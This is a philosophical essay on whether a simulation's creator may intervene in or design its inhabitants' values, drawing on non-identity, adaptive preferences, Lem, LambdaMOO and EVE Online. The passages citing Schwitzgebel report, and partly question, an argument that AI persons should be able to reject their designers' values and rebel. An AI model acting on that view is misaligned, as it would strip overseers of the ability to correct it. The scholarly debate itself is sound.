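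But some reasons for tolerance, such as the value of choosing one's own life, do not depend on a balance of power. Unequal power can even make restraint more important. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, commenting on the 2019 paper, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then decided how to split the earnings. The player who had done more work thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. People's ideas of fairness tend to suit them. In ordinary life they have to persuade someone with different interests to accept those ideas, but a creator can act on its idea without persuading anyone.

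The inhabitants' dependence on the creator also weakens the analogy. Two countries that disagree about marriage can mostly leave each other alone, but a creator can't do that with its inhabitants because it sets the conditions they live under. That adds to its duty to protect the 100, but gives it no special insight into how the other 900 should live. Dependence also makes the inhabitants' consent harder to trust. If the creator asks 1,000 people whether they would mind losing their swords, some may say whatever they think it wants to hear because they know it can switch them off.

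People who disagree usually have the same kind of body and similar needs, so each side can learn from the other's experience. If one country bans caning in schools and its pupils do just as well, its neighbours have some reason to expect the same result. The creator's experience of peace at home is much weaker evidence about people who come back from the dead. This difference makes human disputes a less exact model, but it gives the creator more reason for restraint. The difference matters less for the attacks on people who refuse to fight, since the creator does not need to have died to understand why someone would object to being stabbed. It would also matter less if the creator were human and had copied the inhabitants from human brains.

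Someone who cannot bear the values of one country can sometimes move to another. Leaving may be expensive or dangerous, but the possibility still protects people a little, because a government loses taxpayers when people leave. The simulation's inhabitants cannot leave, so they could not escape the creator's mistakes. This strengthens the case against imposing a disputed ideal on the 900, and also the case for protecting the 100, who cannot escape their neighbours either.

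The creator is also far less accountable than people are to each other. The economist Herbert Gintis, in another comment on the 2019 paper, argues that lethal weapons transformed early human politics. Once any man could kill any other while he slept, nobody could rule by strength alone, and leaders had to persuade their followers. The duelling world has lost much of this protection, because a bully stabbed at night is back in the morning, and no weapon there can reach the creator. People who impose their values on others usually have to live among those they have angered, and may lose their position if enough of them object. The creator's colleagues might criticise it, and the laws of its own world might restrain it, but the duellists cannot appeal to either. Because they can do so little to correct the creator's mistakes, it has a stronger reason not to risk making them.

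## Whether making the inhabitants agree removes the objection

A creator that does not want to overrule anybody could make people who already agree with it. Suppose it leaves the duelling world alone and starts a second world, where death also lasts one night. It designs 1,000 inhabitants who love peace and find swordplay disgusting, and who are grateful when they learn they were designed this way. The creator avoids the argument it had with the 900, because nobody in the second world wants to duel.

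If it is acceptable to make the inhabitants agree with their creator's values, the creator could escape most objections to imposing those values by imposing them early enough. But the same method would work for any value, including obedience to the creator.

### The case that this wrongs nobody

The peace-lovers want a peaceful life and enjoy having one, so peace meets Railton's requirement that a person's good must appeal to that person. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends a more controversial practice: designing robots as intelligent as we are to want to serve human ends. He argues that nothing is wrong with this if the robots enjoy the work and their desires would survive careful reflection. They would be like a person who likes washing dishes. If he is right, designing people who want to live in peace with each other should be easier to defend.

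The peace-lovers also seem unable to complain that the creator should have designed them differently, because a different design would have produced different people. This is a version of the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. If she waited several years, she could give a child a better start, but it would be a different child, from a different egg. Her actual child has a life worth living and cannot say that waiting would have made him better off. Most people still think she should have waited, and the problem is to explain why if her choice is worse for nobody.

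In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child's life is still worth living, and without the contract this child would almost certainly never have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong. He thinks they look wrong because we are used to assuming that someone who is badly off has been made worse off. The entry counters that philosophers who clearly distinguish being badly off from being made worse off still condemn Parfit's cases.

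Some philosophers explain the wrong by appealing to rights. Suppose an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The agent has saved Smith's life but still wronged him. Similarly, the couple may have violated the slave child's rights without making him worse off. Parfit's answer was that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect have waived the right, much as we assume that an unconscious patient would agree to urgent heart surgery. This answer is much weaker when the creator has also designed the gladness, because a right that lapsed whenever its holder approved of the violation would give no protection against someone who could manufacture the approval.

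The non-identity defence has another weakness in a simulation. Parfit's cases work because a different egg or sperm makes a different person, but a creator can set values directly. Before an inhabitant first wakes, the creator could change one setting from loving peace to loving duels and leave her memory, sense of humour and parents as they were. A soldier who becomes a pacifist is still the same man, so the same woman could plausibly have woken with either value. If so, her existence depends on the creator but not on that setting. Even if she has no complaint about how well her life is going, she can still ask why the creator chose her convictions, and it cannot answer that she would not have existed with different ones.

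### Preferences that fit the available options

The political theorist Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is one that formed to fit his limited options. His contentment is therefore a poor argument for keeping the grapes out of reach. Elster distinguished this kind of change, which happens without the fox's awareness, from deliberately changing one's own desires, as when a smoker sets out to dislike cigarettes.

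If the creator disabled the swords and the 900 said 20 years later that duelling had been overrated, Elster would give us reason to doubt them. The peace-lovers are different because their swords work and they never had to give up a wish to use them. Their defender can add that everyone starts with desires they did not choose. We dislike the taste of rotten meat, for example, and nobody thinks this dislike is an adaptation to deprivation.

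Martha Nussbaum argued that satisfaction is a bad measure of how people are doing, because people adapt to deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who lacked a reliable supply of clean water and did not consider themselves malnourished until they learned of their condition from a government programme. She proposed instead a list of capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. By this standard, it would be wrong to design people who are happy to starve, but the peace-lovers are healthy and safe. Critics usually reply that somebody has to write the list. This is a serious problem if the creator writes it, because it could include whatever it liked and then design people to match.

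Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warned against assuming that people with adaptive preferences cannot think for themselves. A woman who lets her husband eat first may know that she is hungry and be trading food for security. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Outsiders can therefore check their suspicions by improving the conditions and seeing what people then want. The peace-lovers pass this test. But the test works only on people whose preferences can change. A creator could program a starving population to remain content with hunger even when offered plenty of food, and their refusal to eat would then be evidence only of how they were programmed.

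### Contented servants

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss several beings that are delighted to be used. One is a cow from a Douglas Adams novel that introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day, recommends its rump and takes offence when somebody orders a salad. Another is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile and shares whatever political opinions his owner has. A third is an artificial soldier that plans for after the war like everyone else in its platoon, but will throw itself in front of a truck that has a 5% chance of killing a human comrade.

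Schwitzgebel and Garza think the cow lacks self-respect. It has the same capacities as the diners, yet it treats its life as worth less than their dinner. They blame its makers for this, and propose that any being with moral standing like ours should be able to appreciate its own value. They also object that Robo-Jeeves's desires depend on his owner's in a way that is not mutual. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must have the same circular preferences.

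Petersen's best reply is his comparison with employees, since people often take jobs serving others. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, answers with the example of a custodian who has cleaned the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s. The custodian likes his work, enjoys brief intellectual conversations with the professors and spends his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. He has self-respect. He would leave if the conditions became bad, and he would not give up the motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. A robot that lived as he does would be an equal, even though its job was cleaning.

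Schwitzgebel also asks us to imagine looking at a train full of passengers in a mirror and respecting all of them. It would be strange to recognise one as yourself and decide that this one did not matter. He admits that his argument will probably not persuade classical utilitarians, because a world of delighted servants contains much pleasure and very little suffering. Bales (2024) argues instead, in *Against Willing Servitude*, that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. The servants Bales has in mind want only things related to their service.

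The peace-lovers are not servants and can value themselves as much as they value anyone else. Their creator could still make them too peaceful. If they would rather lose their houses than push a burglar out of the door, they have a milder form of the cow's problem. Schwitzgebel thinks people should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress them badly enough. A creator that agreed with him would have to design inhabitants who loved peace but were prepared to fight for themselves, possibly against the creator.

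### What a designer holds over the designed

Jürgen Habermas raised a different worry in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), which is about parents who choose their children's genes. A child can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she cannot do the same with genes her parents chose. Habermas thought this would leave designer and designed permanently unequal, and that the child might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can presume that the child would agree.

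A critic can reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that someone with a talent for music can always decline to play. This is a good reply about talents but a weaker one about convictions. A woman whose parents designed her talent can still ask whether she likes what they did, but an inhabitant has to judge the creator's design using convictions the creator chose.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis imagined "Conditioners", people with the scientific power to give all later generations whatever values they chose. He argued that this would not make humanity more powerful, because one generation would be exercising power over all the others. He also thought that the Conditioners, having put themselves above ordinary morality, would have only their own impulses to guide them. The second claim is easy to dispute, since a creator could keep its own conscience while designing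 other people's. The first is easier to defend. All parents influence their children, but the children also hear from grandparents, teachers and neighbours, including some their parents dislike. A creator that designs everybody removes these other influences.

If a creator designs 1,000 people to agree with its view of duelling, their agreement is no evidence that the view is right. Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its story is true, and a creator that cites this agreement makes the same mistake. This should worry even a creator with no interest in the inhabitants' independence, because its view of duelling might be wrong.

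Joel Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) concerns rights that children can exercise only once they are adults, but that parents can violate in advance by closing off the choices. He discusses Amish families in the United States who wanted their children to leave school after the eighth grade. The standard reply is that no childhood leaves every future open, since an hour of violin practice is an hour without football. Feinberg's claim is more plausible if the right is only to a reasonable range of futures and the ability to choose among them. The peace-lovers have this if the creator has closed off only duelling, but not if it has also settled their views about courage, honour and what makes a life worth living.

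### Whether it is enough that inhabitants can change their minds

Habermas's contrast suggests a test. Perhaps upbringing gives people values they can revise, whereas programming gives them values they are stuck with.

Schwitzgebel and Garza offer two good cases for testing whether agreement removes the objection. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft that wakes in orbit and immediately plunges into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission, which it regards as the free expression of its deepest values. Second Probe grows up with loving robot parents, goes to robot school, decides to become a solar scientist and eventually does the same. By then, the two may be physically and psychologically identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more its own than Sun Probe's is.

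If the probes are otherwise identical, they are presumably about equally able to revise their values at launch. The difference must be that Second Probe has had years to use that ability. The other probe has only the three days of its fall into the Sun, which is too short for the ability to be worth much. This fits Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal to give beings that can reflect on their values an extended opportunity to explore others and perhaps change their minds.

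Revisability also does not reliably distinguish upbringing from programming. Some people raised in a strict religion leave it but feel guilty for the rest of their lives about working on the Sabbath. A creator could program a mild liking for peace that fades unless experience supports it. So the test is useful for judging how someone instilled a value by either method, and some parents would fail it.

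A creator could also cheat by making inhabitants who can revise any value but never feel inclined to. Schwitzgebel rules this out by requiring a *tendency* to reconsider the designer's values. It is hard to test for this tendency by counting changes of mind, since people who never come to approve of torture may simply be right about it. A better test would be whether the peace-lovers' opinions respond to reasons. If they hate killing because it destroys a life, it should make some difference to them that in their world the victim loses only an afternoon.

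If a creator gives its inhabitants a fair chance to reconsider, some may reject its idea of the good and, for example, take up fencing with real swords. The creator has to accept this, so it cannot use design to guarantee their agreement.

### Altering minds and altering surroundings

*Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022) compares two devices that Stanisław Lem invented for making a society peaceful. In the novel *Return from the Stars*, an astronaut comes home to Earth, where 127 years have passed, and finds that everyone has undergone betrization, a compulsory treatment that acts on the developing brain early in life. It reduces aggressive drives by 80 to 88%, and only 18% of treated people can act out a murder, even on a dummy. They don't need a rule to keep them from killing, because it doesn't occur to them.

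In *Observation on the Spot*, the inhabitants of the planet Encia live in an ethicosphere, an environment full of microscopic machines that stop them from hurting each other but not from wanting to. The director of the institute responsible for it invites the visitor Ijon Tichy to slap him. When Tichy tries, his sleeve goes as stiff as a metal pipe. He takes off his jacket and shirt and tries again, and the floor becomes so slippery that he falls.

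Betrization would remove the duellists' wish to fight, while the ethicosphere would only stop them from acting on it. Disabling every sword in the duelling world would be a crude version of the ethicosphere. Lem's version is more sophisticated because it looks for physical signs of aggression in the attacker and fear in the victim. Kobiela notes that it could in theory leave a well-matched sadomasochistic couple alone. It might also leave willing duellists alone, but the machines would need to distinguish the fear of someone who has refused to fight from the nerves of someone who has agreed to.

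Lem had doubts about both devices. His astronaut finds the people of the new Earth shallow and incurious, and considers betrization a mutilation. Kobiela replies that the treatment also cuts people's willingness to take personal risks by 87%, which may explain much of the dullness, and that one can imagine a treatment that removes only aggression. Lem objected that the ethicosphere restrains people from outside rather than through their own morality. A computer in the novel that simulates Bertrand Russell's personality compares it to a vast number of invisible straitjackets. Kobiela finds this unconvincing, because a prison takes away a person's liberty while the ethicosphere only makes bad acts ineffective. That is fair about assault, but less fair about anything the inhabitants have agreed to do, because making such an act ineffective takes away its whole point.

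A large advantage of the ethicosphere is that people can still disagree with it. In the novel, they travel to a neighbouring country to get away from the machines, and some of them kidnap Tichy and try to kill him. Kobiela mentions that the critic Łukasz Kucharczyk considers the ethicosphere morally worse than betrization because it leaves people so frustrated. Their frustration is bad for them, but whoever runs the system can see from it that something may be wrong. Betrized people would not complain even if the treatment were a mistake.

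The non-identity problem does not help a creator that uses betrization either, because the treatment acts on children who already exist and would have grown up without it.

### Being manipulated and being responsible

A creator might argue that its designs leave the inhabitants' agency intact, so their actions and values are still their own. The debate about free will offers some support for this argument. Derk Pereboom imagines four cases in which a man called Plum kills White. In the first, scientists control Plum's brain directly. In the second, they have programmed how he deliberates, and in the third, his family and community have trained him rigorously. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between the cases makes him responsible in the last.

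An argument about simulations turns this around:

1. If we are in a simulation, we are manipulated.
2. Even if we are in a simulation, we are morally responsible for what we do.
3. We are in a simulation.
4. So people can be both manipulated and responsible.

The first premise relies on a similarity in structure between the two cases. In both, someone sets up a starting state, rules or causes take over, and a person then acts in ways that seem to be up to them. The second premise draws support from the fact that a simulated society would contain persons, real actions, and neighbours who resent cruelty and appreciate kindness. The third premise is the most controversial, but the argument hardly needs it, since one possible simulation with responsible people in it would be enough. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Pereboom could answer that simulated people who resent each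 other are making the same mistake we make when we do so.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not clear the manipulator, because one person's responsibility for an act does not reduce another's. If a cult leader trains a follower to rob a bank, the police can arrest both. If Plum is guilty of murder, so are the scientists. And if the peace-lovers are responsible for their kindness, they are agents who can ask their creator to justify what it did to them.

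### Reaching agreement by trial and error

The peaceful world depends on the creator getting its inhabitants right the first time. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what might happen if the creator does not. They ask what alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that fit human values, would involve if those systems had moral standing.

In one story, a company called OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation based on thousands of human brain scans. To see what she will do, it lets her think she has escaped into the real world. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It links unwanted thoughts with stress and fear until she stops having them, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Before even a limited release, she goes through more than ten million subjective years of this. By the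 end, she holds her values deeply and they feel like her own.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. They think anyone who creates such a system has strong moral reasons to align it, and they do not claim that doing so ethically is impossible. They conclude that people should delay making such systems until they have resolved these problems.

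The company could try to obtain Emma's consent. But it would have to engineer that consent through the same process that requires it, and Emma could hardly give informed consent when the company has systematically deceived her. The company could also argue that her life is good on the whole and that it would otherwise not have created her. Bradley and Saad reply, using an example from Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to steal $1,000 from her. In addition, the earlier Emmas whom the company deleted never got the good life.

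Schwitzgebel goes further in his own 2025 paper, concluding that no AI system with humanlike moral standing should be both safe and aligned, unless that were the only way to save humanity. He calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He objects to this combination because he thinks anyone with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression. His conclusion depends on these demanding definitions. A designer could aim for something weaker, such as a decent character who would not hurt people without good reason and would not put up with abuse. We try to raise our children to be roughly like this, and we accept that we sometimes fail.

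Bradley and Saad also consider the defence that treating Emma well would endanger humanity. They are sceptical of it, but it at least appeals to a serious risk. The creator of the peaceful world cannot use this defence, because gardeners inside a simulation do not threaten anyone outside it.

### New people and converted ones

If the creator needs 50 attempts to produce the peace-lovers it wants, and each attempt contains 1,000 conscious people, the 49 failed attempts leave 49,000 people who did not turn out as it intended. It could look after them, which would mean running 49 worlds it does not like. It could delete them, which would be mass killing. Or it could edit them until they agreed, but that would be conversion, which it cannot defend in the way it defends making new people.

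The same is true of the 900. They already exist and have values, and they would go on existing if the creator left them alone. They can therefore compare their lives with and without the change, and at present they would refuse it. They would approve afterwards, but so would the Algerians in Walzer's example after drinking the Swedes' chemical.

If the creator counted the inhabitants' later approval anyway, it could end the conflict in the duelling world more quickly by editing the 100 to love being stabbed, instead of editing the 900 to love peace. Everyone would agree, nobody would dread anything, and the creator would alter only a ninth as many minds. If that is monstrous, the inhabitants' agreement cannot be what makes converting the 900 acceptable. The creator would have to argue that peace is better for them or better in itself, which is the dispute it had hoped to avoid by editing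 them.

The creator might try a slower method and give every newborn in the duelling world a love of peace. No one would lose a conviction they already held, and the duelling culture would die out with the last of the 900. But these children would have existed without the treatment, and most would have learned to love what their parents love. Habermas's and Feinberg's objections apply fully to their treatment, and their parents would also have a complaint.

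A duellist might also ask for the change. Suppose her deaths in duels keep making her miss breakfast with her children, and she wants to stop enjoying duelling. She resembles Elster's smoker more than his fox, since she is using values she already has to decide which others to keep. If the creator explains what the change will do and she still wants it, the creator has her consent before altering her mind.

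## Which interventions could be legitimate

Bartle calls every creator a tyrant because nobody can agree to the laws of their world before they exist. However, a duellist who asks the creator to change her desires can agree to that change before it happens.

If legitimacy required prior consent, no creator or country could be legitimate. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls noted that nobody literally joins a society voluntarily, because each of us is born into a particular position in a particular society. He asked instead which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in "The Original Position" (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. He was right that imagined consent does not bind anyone, but imagining it can still help a creator to be fair.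 A creator deciding how long death should last has no inhabitants to ask yet, so it can only imagine being any one of them, including one who will dread being killed. If it considers changing that rule generations later, it should ask the inhabitants rather than imagine their answers.

A creator also cannot be neutral, because, as Bartle argues, its choice of physics has already shaped the inhabitants' ethics. This might justify steering them towards good choices, but not removing their options or altering what they want. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend this kind of steering in school cafeterias in *Nudge* (2008). Somebody has to decide which food comes first, and children tend to take what they see first, so the manager may as well put the fruit before the cake. This is acceptable largely because a child who wants cake can still easily get it. The argument would not justify banning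 cake, let alone operating on the children to make them dislike it.

The fact that some influence is unavoidable therefore excuses only the choices the creator had to make. At the start, it had to decide whether death would be temporary or permanent, even if it chose badly. Later, it can also leave the rule alone. That isn't neutral either, because people continue to be stabbed under it. But by then the inhabitants have built friendships and reputations around the rule, so changing it disrupts their lives in a way that setting it did not.

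Suppose the creator discovers that a typing error in its code makes sword wounds hurt ten times as much as it intended. Because the mistake was its own, it has a strong reason to offer a correction. But it cannot claim merely to be restoring the world to its proper state, because only the creator ever considered that state proper. The inhabitants have admired one another's courage in facing this pain for generations, and to them the correction would be a change like any other.

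### LambdaMOO's attempt at self-government

Some creators of virtual worlds have tried to give up their power. The best-documented attempt took place in LambdaMOO, a text-only world. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*, Pavel Curtis, a researcher at the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto, opened it to the public in February 1991. Players could program new rooms, objects and commands. Curtis and a few other administrators, known as wizards, made the rules, settled quarrels and occasionally destroyed the characters of players who kept misbehaving.

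The legal scholar Mnookin, in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*, writes that this became too much for the wizards, with more than 800 people a week connecting from almost 30 countries. Curtis announced that the wizards would leave discipline to the players and act only as technicians, "whether or not you independent adults wish it". The wizards later dated this announcement to 9 December 1992.

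A few months later, a player called Mr Bungle used a programmed doll to make it appear that other people's characters were committing sexual violence in a crowded room. The Village Voice's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) made the incident famous. Nobody knew who now had the authority to expel him. One wizard eventually expelled him on his own initiative, which alarmed some players as much as the offence had. In response, Curtis set up a system of petitions and ballots. Bartle quotes a complaint that Curtis was "dictatorially imposing universal suffrage on an unconsulted populace".

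A petition needed ten signatures before a wizard would check it. The wizard could reject it for being vague, unworkable or likely to break the law, but not for being unwise. If it then gathered enough further signatures, it went to a two-week ballot and needed twice as many votes for as against. Players had passed 44 measures by February 1996, including one that let experienced players throw out a badly behaved guest for an hour.

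They also ran their own arbitration system, in which volunteers could order anything from community service to permanent banishment. In one case, a player kept using commands that moved other people's characters against their will to places such as "the cinder pile". Anyone could type a command to refuse such moves, and some players thought this was enough protection. Others thought people should not have to defend themselves against him. The arbitrator eventually limited him to basic communication for two months, under a new status modelled on how a day-care centre treats unruly four-year-olds.

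The players managed disputes like this one but could not agree on what kind of legal system they wanted, or whether they wanted one. A measure against virtual rape won a majority, 541 votes to 379, but failed because it needed two to one. A proposed supreme court also won a majority but failed. Opponents of the legislation proposed letting players settle disputes by hitting each other with toy bats, and that proposal lost 376 to 345. Many of the people who had built the community gradually stopped logging in.

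On 16 May 1996, the wizards announced that they would make social decisions again. They had found it impossible to separate technical decisions from social ones, and were tired of being harassed whenever they failed. Some players called the day black Thursday, according to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*. A ballot to approve the wizards' return passed by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions, so fewer than half of those who took part voted yes. One opponent compared the vote to "consenting to the sunrise every morning", since the wizards had already decided. Mnookin thinks, however, that some players sincerely preferred rule by wizards and that many were relieved to see the bickering end.

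The wizards did offer the players one substantial power, the power to shut LambdaMOO down by a simple majority vote. In March 1997, players voted against a shutdown by 1,406 to 95.

The wizards' reason for taking control back helps to explain Bartle's view that a creator cannot abdicate. A wizard who turned a petition into code had to decide what it meant, which was already a form of governing. The creator of the duelling world would have the same trouble if it promised to do only maintenance. For example, if a fault in the program let swords pass straight through shields one time in 50, fixing it would help everyone who fights with a shield at the expense of everyone who does not. The wizards also argued that as long as LambdaMOO ran on one machine at one site, the law would hold somebody responsible for it. A creator might therefore have to keep final control even if it found a way to give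 it up.

### EVE Online's elected council

Since 2008, players of the space game EVE Online have elected a Council of Stellar Management to advise its developer, CCP Games. Council members see plans early and comment on them, but CCP Games' *CSM Whitepaper* says they do not vote on features. Voters in most democracies can replace their legislators, but the company says this "cannot be emulated" in a world that relies on its technical support. CCP Games' *What is this Council of Stellar Management anyway?* adds that the council has no formal powers within the company.

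Bartle thinks a compromise like this is the most players can get. Sooner or later they will ask for something the developers could provide but don't want to, which designers call asking for a pony. Under an arrangement like EVE's, everyone at least knows in advance who will decide on such requests.

There is some evidence that the company listens. Slashdot's *CCP Speaks On Player-Elected Advisors For EVE Online* reports a count by one of the company's researchers, who found that the council had raised 128 topics and the company had turned down nine. The rest had been added to the list of future work or moved up it, but had not necessarily been completed. Alexander Gianturco argued in Game Developer (2012) that player governments are a useful check on developers' hubris, though he was the council's chairman at the time and so not a neutral witness. CCP Games' *CSM 20* (2025) invited candidates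 for a twentieth council, so the arrangement has lasted much longer than LambdaMOO's democracy. However, a company might also keep a council because it is good publicity.

EVE's rules give players a right to unlimited interaction within the game's natural laws, which the company admits leaves them "wholly unprotected" from the consequences. Those consequences usually involve spaceships, but it would be disastrous for a creator to adopt the same rule in the duelling world, because the 100 would have no protection from anyone who wanted to stab them.

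Both cases are weak evidence about simulated inhabitants, because the players were human beings who could log off. Leaving an online community can still be a serious loss for someone who has spent years building a reputation there, as David Johnson notes in the same collection as Mnookin, but the person survives. Players who leave also stop paying for their subscriptions, which gives a company a reason to listen that a creator does not have. LambdaMOO's players could vote on its physics without altering themselves, but simulated inhabitants who voted to reduce pain would be voting to change how their own minds worked.

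The cases are better evidence about creators. Curtis sincerely wanted to stop ruling, and the players he ruled could complain to him directly, yet his withdrawal lasted less than three and a half years. A creator's promise never to interfere again deserves some scepticism, even if the creator means it.

### Six tests for a creator

The inhabitants cannot consent to their world beforehand or vote its creator out, but they could still judge a proposed change by standards that political philosophers have developed for human governments.

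One standard is whether the inhabitants could accept the change on their own terms. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls observes that people who reason carefully still disagree about how to live, because the evidence is complicated and they have had different experiences. He concludes that, at least on fundamental matters, citizens may use political power over each other only on terms that all of them can reasonably be expected to endorse. They can endorse the same terms for different reasons, as a Catholic and an atheist might when they both support religious freedom. Estlund's requirement of acceptability to all qualified points of view belongs to the same tradition.

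Rawls denies a veto to "unreasonable" people, who will not keep to fair terms even if others do. A creator could easily abuse this exclusion, and even an honest one would find some cases difficult. A duellist, for example, might think that anyone who refuses a challenge deserves to be attacked, and accept the same treatment himself. Rawls would probably call him unreasonable for denying other people the right to decide for themselves. But the duellist may never have believed in that right, so the test is less neutral than it appears.

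The creator should also be able to act openly. Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret. This would rule out blunting every sword by 1% a year in the hope that nobody noticed. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed, arguing in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. But if a creator keeps a policy secret, nobody can tell it that the policy is a mistake. Kant recognised that openness is not enough, because someone with overwhelming power does not need to hide their plans.

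Reversibility matters because the creator may be wrong. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper favored small reforms that people can check and correct over attempts to rebuild a whole society to a plan. He also thought that stopping bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage mattered more than deciding who should rule. In a simulation, reversing a change has to mean restoring the old rule from now on, because going back to a saved copy would erase everything that had happened since the copy was made. The creator could also make a change expire after a year unless the inhabitants voted to renew it.

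The test of least interference comes from Gerald Dworkin's essay "Paternalism" (1972), which argues that a society must achieve its aim without restricting liberty if it can, even if doing so is expensive or inconvenient. Suppose each of the 900 willing duelists fights another once a month, which makes 900 × 12 ÷ 2 = 5,400 duels a year. Suppose also that, once a year, someone attacks each of the 100 who refuse to fight. Disabling every sword would stop those 100 attacks but also prevent all 5,400 willing duels, or 54 for each attack stopped. Making swords fail only against people who have refused to fight would stop the same 100 attacks without preventing any willing duels.

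People who reject a change should preferably have a way out of it, because staying does not show consent if they cannot realistically leave. David Hume argued in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant no more consents to his government by staying than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Robert Nozick gave exit a much larger role in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagined many communities living by whatever rules they liked, provided that anyone could leave. Rawls was more doubtful, because he thought that leaving one's country means giving up so much that the right to emigrate does not make its authority voluntary. An exit therefore makes an imposition easier to bear, but the imposition still has to be justified.

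Finally, the creator should have to answer to somebody. Locke ridiculed the idea that people would submit to an absolute ruler to escape the dangers of living without a government, comparing it to avoiding polecats and foxes but feeling safe with lions. The 100 could say the same of a creator that protected them from their neighbours but answered to nobody. Pettit's objection to kind masters also supports making the creator accountable.

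Bartle suggests that a wronged inhabitant might appeal first to her own government, then to the designers, then to the courts of the designers' world if she could reach them, and after that to whatever gods that world has. He wonders how a court would handle a complaint that the designers' version of ageing amounted to a slow and painful execution. He also warns that lawmakers who restrict designers too much become the gods themselves. In 2008, he asked a workshop of designers how they would feel if a government ordered them to build democracy into their worlds, and they all gave the same answer, which he does not disclose.

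A court could avoid taking over the design if it could only block changes. The creator would propose a change to the physics, an advocate would speak for the inhabitants, and both creator and court would have to agree to the change. Together they would have as much power as the creator had before, but neither could use it on a whim. The court should not be able to block emergency repairs for long, because the inhabitants might starve during the delay.

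### Six acts in the duelling world

In the comparison below, the creator announces each act in advance, and a court of this kind can hear complaints about it. An act fails on openness or answerability only if these arrangements could not work for it.

| Act | Acceptable to the inhabitants | Open | Reversible | Least interference | Way out | Answerable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
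| Disabling all weapons | No | Yes | For some years | No | No | Yes | Not legitimate |
| Protecting only the unwilling | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | People can waive their own protection | Yes | Legitimate |
| Removing pain | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Only if each person chooses | Only if each person chooses | Yes | Legitimate as an option |
| Rewriting desires | No | Beforehand | In theory | No | No | Hardly | Legitimate only on request |
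| Speaking openly | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Legitimate without threats |
| Ending the simulation | No | Yes | No | No | No | Not afterwards | Not legitimate |

Disabling all weapons fails mainly because the creator can protect the 100 without it. Realists who think that knowing the truth about duelling entitles the creator to enforce it would reject this verdict. So would anyone who thinks that making the inhabitants gives the creator an owner's authority over them, because an owner would not need to pass any of the tests.

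The creator could help the 30 who hate living among duellists by setting aside a valley where no weapon works and letting anyone move there or leave. This would achieve part of what disarmament was for without taking duelling away from the 900. The 30 might have to leave their friends behind, and the only doctor might prefer to stay with the duellists. But the creator could make the valley as fertile and pleasant as the rest of the world, which few governments can do for people they ask to move.

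Protecting only the unwilling is the easiest intervention to justify. Followers of Walzer might still call the attacks ordinary oppression and say the creator should keep out. People who think a creator must protect its inhabitants would instead object that this measure does too little for anyone whose neighbours' contempt pushes them into accepting a challenge.

One remedy would be to let people refuse duels in secret, as they vote in a secret ballot. Everyone could know the rule without knowing who was using it. If a woman felt forced to accept a challenge, she could refuse silently, and her opponent's sword would fail. To hide the reason, the creator could also make swords fail at random in 5% of willing duels. With 5,400 willing duels a year, that would be 270 random failures. If there were also 100 silent refusals, only about 27% of the 370 failures would come from a refusal, so she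 could plausibly blame bad luck. People might still become suspicious if every sword anyone raised against her failed. The random failures would also spoil 270 duels for people who had done nothing wrong, so the creator should ask the duellists whether they would accept this.

Some duellists would object if the creator removed pain, even out of kindness, because a fight without pain takes no courage. Letting each person adjust their own pain seems to respect both those who want to keep it and those who don't. But someone who feels nothing has an advantage in a sword fight, so duellists who wanted to keep their pain might have to give it up to win, much as doping puts honest cyclists at a disadvantage. If everyone's setting were visible, duellists could agree on terms before they fought.

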